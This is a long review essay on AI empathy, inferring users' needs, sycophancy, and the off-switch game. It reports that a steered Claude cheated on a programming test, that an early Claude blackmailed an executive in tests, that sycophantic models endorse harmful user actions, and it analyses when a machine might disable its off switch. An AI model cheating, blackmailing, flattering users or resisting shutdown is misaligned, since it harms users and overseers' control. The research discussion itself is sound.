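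Steering showed that the vector could cause the flattery. Pushing the model towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and pushing it away made it less sycophantic but harsher. For example, one user was afraid to paint disasters because they believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude said coincidence was the most likely explanation and suggested that the user might talk to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it told the user to stop fearing the "gift" and to paint hopeful scenes. At −0.1, it rejected the belief more bluntly and did not mention the fear.

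Inzlicht and colleagues worried about chatbots that sympathise with everything, and this is one way such a chatbot could arise. It also makes "loving" a doubtful measure of concern, because a friend who was moved to protect the painter would not encourage the delusion. But the vector's name comes from the stories, which were mostly about people being affectionate, and affection doesn't always make people honest with each other. Steering is also a crude intervention, and a person who took a drug that made them adore everyone they met would probably agree with too much as well.

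Claude's normal reply was both warm and honest to some degree, so the result doesn't mean that developers must choose between the two. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to disagree warmly, as a trusted adviser would, but they haven't tested whether this would break the link between the vector and flattery.

### Asking models about their own empathy

Psychologists usually measure empathy with tests and questionnaires, and some researchers have given these to language models. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, tested eleven models available in 2024. On a test of which emotion a situation would cause, GPT-4o got 80% right, compared with 71% for psychology students in Sydney. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got perfect scores on stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, although the human comparison group was children.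 Some of them had more trouble identifying emotions from photographs of eyes. Claude got only 40% right, compared with 67% for master's students in Milan.

The models did far worse on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people about their own emotional responses to others. Their scores ranged from 0 to 14, while psychology undergraduates averaged about 44. Williams and Rosman interpret this as high cognitive empathy combined with low affective empathy.

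The first half of that interpretation is reasonable for written situations, because those questions have right answers. The second half relies on how the models were trained to describe themselves, so a low score may show only that a model was trained to deny having feelings. If a model had scored 60, few people would have concluded that it felt more than the students did. Williams and Rosman note that researchers question whether such questionnaires measure shared feeling even in people.

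The scores also look odd because five of the models scored exactly zero, which requires the lowest-scoring response to every question. One of them, TinyLlama, had answered only 24% of the emotion questions correctly, so it probably didn't understand the questionnaire well enough to describe itself consistently. Refusals to answer, or the way the researchers scored them, might explain the zeros better than a total lack of empathy.

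Steering experiments give another reason to distrust self-reports, which can miss a state that strongly affects what a model does. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with a vector for "desperate" and asked how it felt, it answered that it was "functional and responsive right now". The same vector made Claude cheat much more often in a programming test that it could pass only by cheating, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its written reasoning.

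### Whether the findings hold up elsewhere

Independent researchers have repeated the part of the Anthropic study that examined how emotion vectors are arranged, using models whose internal numbers are public. In Claude, the main difference between the vectors correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people consider each emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 in Google's Gemma 2 27B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models.

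Intensity was less reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues got correlations of up to 0.45 with stories written by one model but no more than 0.21 with stories written by the other. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, close to the original 0.66, but did not count it as a successful replication because it appeared only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included.

Hollowell's model had no training as an assistant, which supports the Anthropic team's view that these representations come mainly from learning to predict human writing. But the successful part of the replication provides little evidence of empathy. Much of the arrangement was already present in the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to each word before considering context, and grouping words with similar meanings, such as "sad" and "gloomy", doesn't require empathy. Neither replication tested steering or the separate vectors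 for speaker and listener, so the evidence for those results still comes mainly from one company's work on one model.

Some psychologists also dispute the name "functional emotions". In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say an emotion must involve interpreting a situation and then reorganising how the whole system works, but they don't require a body or conscious feelings. In a frightened person, for example, attention narrows and decisions speed up until the danger has passed. They think Claude partly meets the interpretation requirement, but that its vectors are closer to concepts of emotions than to emotions. They add that human emotions vary a great deal from one occasion to the next, while each of Claude's vectors is consistent.

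The point about consistency is weak, because averaging 1,200 stories will produce one vector for sadness however much the stories differ. The vector's existence therefore doesn't show that every instance of sadness looks the same inside the model. The point about reorganisation is stronger. Goldenberg and Gross say that a language model's computation has a fixed structure and that its attention doesn't narrow. The structure is fixed, but the weight the model gives each earlier word depends on its activations, so an emotion vector could in principle change what the model attends to. Researchers could test this by steering a model with "afraid" and measuring whether it gives more weight to threatening words, and for how long.

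### What each position can claim

Those who believe that empathy requires conscious feeling can accept all these results, because none of them shows that Claude feels anything. The results are more awkward for Montemayor and colleagues, who didn't require qualia and allowed that emotions might be judgements. A state that registers a cheerful user's overdose as terrifying and helps shape the reply is fairly close to such a judgement. They could still agree with Goldenberg and Gross that the state falls short of an emotion, or say that Claude has no life in which the user's death would matter to it. But the results make it harder to argue that a machine can only match outward signs.

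People who want to build empathy into machines can claim that something in a current model already connects another person's distress to a comforting reply, though no designer wrote a formula for this. It is too early to call this connection concern, because the same model can comfort a frightened user and, after a small push, confirm a delusion that is frightening them.

The evidence fits the inference view best. Claude can represent what a user feels, distinguish it from the emotion suited to its own reply, and use both in what it writes. That is a substantial part of cognitive empathy, whether or not any feeling accompanies it. But in nearly all these experiments, the message contained the important clue, such as the dose of Tylenol or the troubled marriage. The widow's request for a weekly grocery delivery contains no such clue, so there is no reason to expect Claude's "lonely" vector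 to be more active if she were avoiding people than if she were just busy.

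## Whether answers, choices and ratings reveal needs

The widow's assistant could try to find out why she wants a grocery delivery by watching what she does, asking her, or looking at how she rates its help. Any of these could mislead it, because she could do the same thing for very different reasons, give an honest answer that is wrong, or give top marks to help that leaves her worse off.

### What behaviour leaves open

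Suppose a woman has turned down five invitations from friends in a row. She may like being alone, or she may miss company but feel too anxious to walk into a room without her husband. In the first case, an AI assistant should help her decline politely. In the second, it might suggest a short visit to one old friend.

An assistant that uses the noisy-rationality formula could easily get this wrong, because the formula treats mistakes as random. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that she values an evening in 1 point more or 1 point less than an evening out. With λ = 1, the formula gives her a 73% chance of refusing an invitation if she prefers staying in and a 27% chance if she prefers going out. After five refusals, the assistant assigns a probability of more than 99% to her preferring to stay in. Random mistakes would rarely lead to five refusals in a row, but anxiety can make her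 refuse every time, even if she would prefer to go out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out a person's values without assuming anything about how rational she is. They modelled her behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases. The machine sees only the actions and has to infer both parts. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the machine can perfectly predict what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help.

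For example, three very different women would all turn down the invitations:

| How she chooses | Value of staying in | Value of going out |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks what she values most | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks what she values least | −1 | 0 |
| Always stays in, whatever she values | 0 | 0 |

A machine that believed she always picks what she values least would try to get her out of the house as often as possible. If it believed she valued nothing, it would conclude that nothing it did could harm her.

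Either of these explanations would sound far-fetched about a neighbour. Scientists often rule out far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express it. Adding only a couple of minus signs to a program that describes a rational person makes it describe an anti-rational person with the opposite values, so those two explanations are about equally simple. All three explanations in the table are also among the simplest possible, because each needs little more than a record of what she does.

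A sensible friend's explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to include how strong her anxiety is and when it affects her. Such details can be peculiar. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A machine that favors simple explanations could therefore reject the sensible one.

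That last step is a conjecture. The shortest program that predicts what people do might well contain something like their values and habits, because these partly cause their behaviour. In that case, the sensible explanation could be as simple as any other. But its anti-rational counterpart would be only a few symbols longer, and no observation could tell the two apart. So somebody has to give the machine an assumption about how people's values relate to their actions.

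Ruling out the absurd explanations doesn't settle how to count the widow's anxiety. Her refusals would look the same whether she would be miserable all evening or her dread would lift ten minutes after she arrived. In the first case, her dread is good evidence of what she values, and she is right to stay in. In the second, it is closer to a mistake in her planning.

### Empathy as a starting assumption

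People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably.

Empathy is a plausible source of these assumptions, though the paper doesn't suggest this. When the widow's neighbour hears about the invitations, she may imagine going to a party alone after forty years of going with a husband. It won't occur to her that the widow stays at home because she hates being there. The neighbour's sense that other people are roughly like her gives her what statisticians call a prior, a probability for each explanation before she has any evidence about this case.

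This is probably compatible with the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, in which people who tried to imagine someone else's point of view became no more accurate. Everyone in those experiments, including those who made no special effort, presumably assumed that other people had ordinary human likes and fears, which is enough to exclude the absurd explanations. Extra effort doesn't help much with choosing between solitude and anxiety as explanations, because people can easily imagine both.

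People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Families might disagree about whether the widow's refusals are proper mourning or a sign of depression.

A language model might get a similar prior from human writing, which records how people interpret behaviour as well as what they do. Letters, novels and advice columns describe many people who stayed at home and wished they had gone out, but hardly any who chose an evening because they knew they would hate it. A model that learns to predict this writing should therefore treat anxiety as a likely explanation for staying at home and anti-rationality as a very unlikely one. Experiments by Wojtowicz and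 colleagues support this, since a language model's general knowledge of people's reasons helped to predict their choices.

One objection is that writing is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. In principle, every sentence ever written is consistent with its writer wanting the opposite of what it says. But the model doesn't have to deduce people's values from scratch. It can learn to reproduce the interpretations that people give, and its developers can supply the assumption missing from the data by deciding to trust those interpretations.

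This is probably enough for an assistant to consider that the widow might be anxious. It will work less well for people whom writers have ignored or misunderstood. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the large share of English-language text in training data biases models towards Western cultures.

Another possible assumption is that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend building this into models of human decisions instead of assuming that mistakes are random. The widow might refuse every invitation because thinking about each one exhausts her and a firm rule saves her the effort. Armstrong and Mindermann thought that turning a similar idea into a working method would be extremely difficult.

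### What people can report about themselves

If the assistant asks the widow why she has stopped seeing her friends, she may give a sincere answer that is wrong. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their own judgements. They rely on everyday theories about what usually causes such judgements, so their explanations are right only when the theories are. The widow may say that parties have become too noisy, since noise is a common reason for disliking them.

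People can still accurately report how something struck them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, note that someone who says she chose a reply because it was helpful may be describing her impression correctly, even if she can't identify what caused it. Similarly, the widow may know that the last party felt unbearable without knowing why.

Chen and colleagues compared the qualities people say they want in AI replies with the qualities they reward when scoring them. They analysed data from 1,396 participants in PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how important various qualities of AI replies were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. Then, in each of several conversations, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to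 100. The analysis covered 29,347 replies from 21 models.

People who gave high priority to a quality tended to favour replies from models that other participants saw as strong on it. But they did not tend to favour replies with more of the textual feature the researchers used to represent that quality. Features not covered by the survey, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely related to people's scores.

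Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even in later conversations, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. However, personal information barely helped predict which replies a person would prefer. It improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everybody's preferences improved them by 1.11 points. Half of the participants had at most six conversations, so there was little evidence about any one person.

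These results suggest that the assistant could learn more from the request "please keep it short" than from the widow's statement that she values clarity. They don't prove that people misjudge their own priorities, because the textual features may have been poor measures of qualities such as creativity. Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of evidence about preferences, and neither kind necessarily matches a need. Someone may ask for short answers and consistently favor them, but need the longer one that mentions a drug's side effects.

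### Wants that adapt to circumstances

A person can also know exactly what she wants and still want too little, because people stop wanting what they can't have, often without noticing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers now call wants formed this way adaptive preferences.

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about lasting poverty and inequality. Someone with little hope of a better life may learn to be content with small pleasures, so her contentment is poor evidence that her life is going well. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were an especially deprived group, but hardly any of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, while nearly half of the widowers did.

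More questions and longer observation may not reveal a need like this. If the widow has spent two years telling herself that parties are tedious, she will sincerely say so, turn down invitations, and give high ratings to an assistant that helps her avoid them. Because her answers, choices and ratings will all agree, the assistant will infer with high confidence that she has no unmet need.

Still, it would be insulting to treat every contented person as self-deceived. A man who can no longer climb mountains may take up chess and come to sincerely love it. A reasonable test is to make the missing option available again and see what the person does. A friend could offer the widow a lift to a small dinner and promise to take her home whenever she likes. If she enjoys it and wants to go again, her lack of interest was probably resignation. If she tries it twice and still prefers to eat at home,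 the assistant should believe her when she says she isn't interested.

### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers should stop treating preferences as the basic target. They criticise four ideas that they find in much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
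- Rational agents maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
- A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which may not fit on a single scale. The widow may not be able to say how much of her independence she would trade for more time with her daughter. The assistant will learn little from any number she gives, but a reward function needs one. Her preferences may also differ between an ordinary Monday and the anniversary of her husband's death, and a rule to satisfy her preferences doesn't specify which ones should count.

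Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have each AI system follow standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant would try to do what a good assistant would do. For example, it might mention to the widow that she would lose her weekly trip to the shop, then arrange the delivery if she still wanted it.

One objection is that people would still rely on their preferences when negotiating the standards. Some would want an assistant to ask a bereaved person about loneliness, and others would call that prying. Russell could also reply that his broad notion of preferences already includes people's wish to keep their abilities. The proposal's criticism seems stronger against the single-number reward models that developers now fit to people's choices than against Russell's broader notion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they don't aim to give a decisive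 argument for any particular claim.

Under this proposal, even an assistant with excellent standards would need evidence to tell whether the widow was lonely, but those standards would give it some guidance on how to behave while it was unsure.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

People often rate a reply more highly because it makes them feel understood. Fabes and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues examined five assistants trained on human feedback. People comparing replies sometimes preferred a well-written one that confirmed the user's beliefs to a more accurate one, and so did models trained to imitate their judgements.

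*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a warm style itself affects accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies, drawn from 1,617 conversations with people, to be warmer while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

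The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11.9 points when the user also mentioned being sad, and by 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The increase was also larger when the user stated a wrong belief. When a message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points in the same analysis when it contained neither.

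*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, gives the example of the myth that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models confirm that this is a myth, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

To check whether any extra training would have done the same damage, the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models mostly kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

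This is good evidence that training for warmth can make models less accurate, but companies have since released newer models and may train them more carefully. The experiment also doesn't show that ratings caused the errors, since the models learned by imitating replies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from human conversation, in which people often soften or avoid the truth to be kind. The effect was largest when users were sad, which is probably when a developer would most want an assistant to be warm.

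### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models approve of what a user has done or plans to do, a kind of sycophancy that tests of factual accuracy can't detect. They gave eleven models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

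The Reddit figure slightly overstates the models' sycophancy, because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had condemned the writer and counted any disagreement with the forum as sycophancy. But a model that sides with the user against the forum about half the time is still a poor guide to how other people will see a quarrel.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds, those who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects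 were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore push it towards sycophancy without intending to.

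The widow might tell her assistant that her daughter keeps nagging her to come to Sunday lunch. If it replies that she has every right to protect her peace, she may feel understood and give the reply the highest rating, even though it leads her not to call her daughter and makes her lonelier.

The experiments don't establish that the sycophantic advice made people's lives worse. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the advice, not what happened to the relationships. In the real quarrels, some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the effect of criticism.

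The results suggest that developers could make an assistant both warm and honest. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a friendly, human-like tone and others in a neutral, machine-like one. People's judgements shifted depending on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, and the tone did not change how far they shifted. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warm, the training also changed what the models said. The danger for the widow is that her assistant agrees with her about her daughter, whatever its tone.

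### Better questions, later ratings and measured outcomes

Follow-up questions are the easiest remedy. They can help a system distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, and the couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment learned far more by asking than by imagining. The research on self-knowledge also suggests that the widow is more likely to know the answer to "What was the last evening out you enjoyed, and what was different about it?" than to "Why don't you go out any more?", which calls for a theory about herself. An assistant should also avoid suggesting the answer it expects, since a person who wants to be agreeable may accept it.

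Questions reveal less about a user's needs when she has adapted to having little, or when the assistant's advice has already changed her mind. In either case, developers could ask her for a rating after she has lived with the results. For example, a month after her grocery deliveries began, she might say that she misses chatting to the cashier, which she couldn't have known on the first day.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers rely too heavily on how people feel during or just after a conversation. The paper reviews evidence that AI companions can reduce long-term loneliness in people who already have a moderate social life, but that prolonged reliance can also make users dependent and less patient with other people. A user who benefits and a user who is harmed might give the same rating after a pleasant chat. The paper also describes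 a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. It doesn't claim that training methods are the only cause of such harms.

Later ratings also have problems. The widow may not remember which advice she followed, and a developer can't easily tell which of two hundred messages affected her rating. People who have stopped using the assistant may never answer. The widow may also get used to seeing nobody and rate the deliveries higher in June than in May. If developers trained on that rating, they would reward the assistant for helping her adapt to isolation.

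Measured outcomes depend less on her opinion than ratings do. Researchers could record whatever she agreed to share, such as whether she is eating properly, how far she can walk without pain, and how often she sees people she likes. Because needs depend on harm, evidence of harm is more direct evidence of a need than a rating is.

Researchers would need a comparison group, because grief often eases without help. Suppose 50% of a group of widowed people are lonely when they start using an assistant, and 40% are lonely six months later. If loneliness falls from 50% to 42% in a similar group without the assistant, the assistant accounts for about 2 points of the 10-point drop. Such studies are slow and expensive, so they could check an assistant's overall effect but could not replace ratings for every reply.

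Somebody also has to choose which outcomes to count, which again requires the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found unavoidable. If a company counted only how often the widow left the house, it might reward an assistant for pestering her. She should have a large part in the choice. She might say that she wants to be well enough to sit through her grandson's school concert in December, and the assistant could ask in January whether she went. But if she has given up on seeing people, she may not think to include that, and her daughter or her doctor may have to suggest it.

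## Whether a system that knows what people need will act on it

Suppose the widow's assistant has worked out that she is lonely. It could encourage her to accept her daughter's invitation to lunch, or it could offer her a paid upgrade with longer chats, because lonely people may be more willing to buy one. The same knowledge would serve either purpose, so the assistant also needs some reason to help her.

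People who worry that AI could know what people need and not act on it often compare it to a psychopath. A philosopher writing in The Conversation argues that artificial systems resemble the popular idea of one, because they can recognise emotions, imitate empathy and use this ability to manipulate people without feeling anything. Montemayor and colleagues drew a similar comparison, and Christov-Moore and colleagues proposed building vulnerable machines partly to avoid sociopathic ones. Psychologists have studied psychopathic people closely enough to test the comparison.

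### What psychopathic people understand

Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) report in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* that about 1% of the general population and 15% to 25% of adult prisoners meet the criteria for psychopathy. Clinicians usually assess it with an interview covering 20 items, including charm, lack of remorse and poor control of behaviour. They score each item from 0 to 2, and in the United States a total of 30 or more leads to a diagnosis.

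In the popular view, psychopathic people understand other people's feelings but don't care about them. According to *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's early descriptions similarly suggested that they could understand emotional information but couldn't use it to guide their behaviour. Some later evidence fits this. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners' psychopathy scores were unrelated to how well they identified emotions from photographs of eyes.

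Other results are less clear. Chang and colleagues found no deficit in working out what other people think, but mixed results for working out what they feel. In one experiment, psychopathic adults could tell from a cartoon that a character loved an object, but had trouble judging whether the character loved the same object as somebody else. In another, adolescents with callous traits were worse than others at following the feelings of people in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with the affective deficit only slightly larger. So the popular view probably exaggerates how well psychopathic people read others.

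According to Chang and colleagues, psychopathic people can take another person's perspective when asked, but tend not to do it spontaneously. Brain scans suggest that many of them may also be able to empathise with other people's pain but not do so by default. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, 121 prisoners looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports that areas involved in empathy became active in the psychopathic prisoners when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined another person's. But *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes a different experiment in which psychopathic people's weaker brain responses became stronger when researchers told them to empathise with the person they were watching.

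A language model could show a similar gap for a different reason. A test question about how a character feels directs the model to those feelings, but a request to book the widow's deliveries doesn't mention hers, so a model with excellent test scores may still ignore them when it arranges her week.

Psychopathic people can also know that something is wrong and do it anyway. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports this finding in its title. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which Aharoni and colleagues asked people to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as ignoring a dress code. People with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in responses, and the paper suggests that intelligent people can pick up the pattern from how others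 use language. Language models learn from the same kind of evidence, so a good score on a test of moral judgement is weak evidence of how a model will behave.

### Where the comparison fails

Psychopathic people have ordinary human drives without the sympathy that usually restrains them. Their goals include money, power and thrills, according to Chang and colleagues. A language model has no human emotional system that could be impaired, and it doesn't start out with a drive for money or thrills. Its lack of shared feeling therefore doesn't by itself make it likely to exploit anyone.

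The philosopher in The Conversation accepts part of this, pointing out that psychopaths set their own purposes while designers give machines theirs. That is a good reason to look at what designers want, but developers don't fully control what a model learns to do. In tests by Sofroniew and colleagues, an early version of Claude sometimes blackmailed an executive although nobody had asked it to.

The essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is more pessimistic. It predicts that a future superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its own ends, unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent it. A reader's comment gives the reply an optimist might make, that a system built by imitating people could keep human-like goals even as further training makes it far more capable. The disagreement is mainly about which goals training produces. A very capable machine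 without sympathy could be dangerous or very helpful, depending on the goal it pursued.

### Whether concern requires feeling

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2014), argues that even people would often do better without shared feeling. By "empathy" he means feeling another person's pain, as distinct from understanding it or having compassion. In Guernica's *the trouble with empathy*, he objects that empathy makes people focus too narrowly on one individual. For example, a donor moved by one sick child may pay for her treatment when the same money could have vaccinated a thousand others. Empathy is also tiring, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy* quotes him as saying that the best doctors and therapists "don’t feel the suffering of others".

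The American Scholar's *Feeling No Pain* replies that most people who praise empathy mean compassion, which Bloom also supports. This is a fair criticism of his use of the word, but the distinction between empathy and compassion still helps in deciding whether a machine should share people's distress.

Bloom's argument doesn't show that a being with no feelings could be good, because the goodness he describes still involves feelings. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Light & Verity* quotes his suggestion that goodness depends less on empathy than on cleverness, self-discipline, fairness and "distanced feelings of compassion and kindness". He would approve of a doctor who feels kindly towards a frightened patient without sharing her fear.

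The neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki have used training to separate compassion from shared suffering. In a study published with colleagues in 2014, they had one group practise sharing other people's suffering and then practise compassion. They showed participants videos of people in distress. Practice in sharing suffering made people feel worse and increased activity in brain areas involved in empathy for pain, while memory training in a control group did neither. Compassion training then reversed the increase in negative feelings, made people feel more positive, and increased activity in a different set of brain areas.

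This is good evidence that people can respond to suffering with warmth instead of distress. However, the participants did the compassion training second, so the earlier training may have influenced how they responded to it. The compassion they learned was also a pleasant feeling, so the study can't show whether concern is possible without any feeling.

Some psychologists think that good moral judgement depends on emotion. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that reasoning about the meanings of words isn't enough to produce a moral response. According to one theory it discusses, people normally learn not to distress others because other people's distress affects them, and psychopathic people fail to learn this. The paper found that psychopathic traits affected people's moral judgements, and it suggests that some earlier studies missed the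 effect because they tested abstract principles instead of judgements about causing distress. Aharoni's sorting experiment offers some support, because scores for the emotional traits of psychopathy predicted worse performance, though overall psychopathy scores did not.

Emotion may not explain the whole difference. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study suggesting that psychopathic people also differ in their understanding of what society considers wrong. Even if children need feelings to learn morality, other kinds of mind might learn it differently. Yoshida and Man's simulated agent, for example, fed its partner because of a number in a formula.

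The argument from emotion is more worrying in new situations. A nurse upset by a patient's pain has a reason to try to relieve it even if no rule mentions that kind of pain. A system that has only learned which answers people approve of might have no such reason. An engineer who wants to build a system without feelings therefore has to give it a goal that also covers harms nobody listed.

### Making the person's reward the machine's goal

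Russell's answer is the assistance game, in which the machine's only reward is the person's reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether such a machine would let a person switch it off. Russell points out that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

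Suppose the widow's groceries now come by van, and her assistant is considering whether to cancel the taxi that used to take her to the shop on Fridays. It thinks there is a 60% chance that cancelling would save her money she would rather keep, which is worth 10 points to her. There is a 40% chance that she values the outing, in which case cancelling is worth −10. The assistant has three options:

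- If it cancels the taxi at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it tells her the plan and lets her switch it off, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The last figure applies when she knows what the outing is worth to her and stops the assistant only if cancelling would harm her. She then prevents the bad result without losing the good one. The assistant does better by deferring to her for the same reason it can do better by asking before it acts.

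Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who always decides correctly is never worse for the machine than going ahead or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly. The gain over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit lost by switching off (6 points in this case) and the expected harm caused by going ahead (4 points), so deferring gains 4 points. The machine has this reason to defer even without sympathy for her or a separate rule that it must obey her.

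### When the person errs or the machine is too sure

People don't always decide correctly. Suppose the widow makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

If she is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 points, much better than acting at once. At 40%, deferring is worth 2 points, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the assistant should cancel the taxi without giving her a chance to object. This can be sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

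The machine's confidence matters too. Here are the results if the plan is still worth either 10 or −10 points:

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which it should not defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With equal stakes, the machine should defer only if it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This is a problem for an assistant that tries to serve needs as well as preferences, because people do misjudge their needs. If the assistant concludes that the widow has talked herself out of wanting company, it will give less weight to her objections. She would then lose her say in the matter, even if the assistant was right.

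Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly modelled a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended their result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might have, and showed that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. A machine that is much less sure than the evidence justifies will be easy to stop but not very useful, and it loses more of its usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. The basic game also assumes that the machine can learn only from the person's decision. If the assistant could learn about the widow's Fridays in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the evidence, and then decide for itself.

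A machine can also have trouble telling what a person's action means. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a machine that treats each action as an ordinary attempt to get what the person wants. If every action that suits her real goal would suit another goal equally well, the machine can't become certain which goal she has, however reliable it assumes she is.

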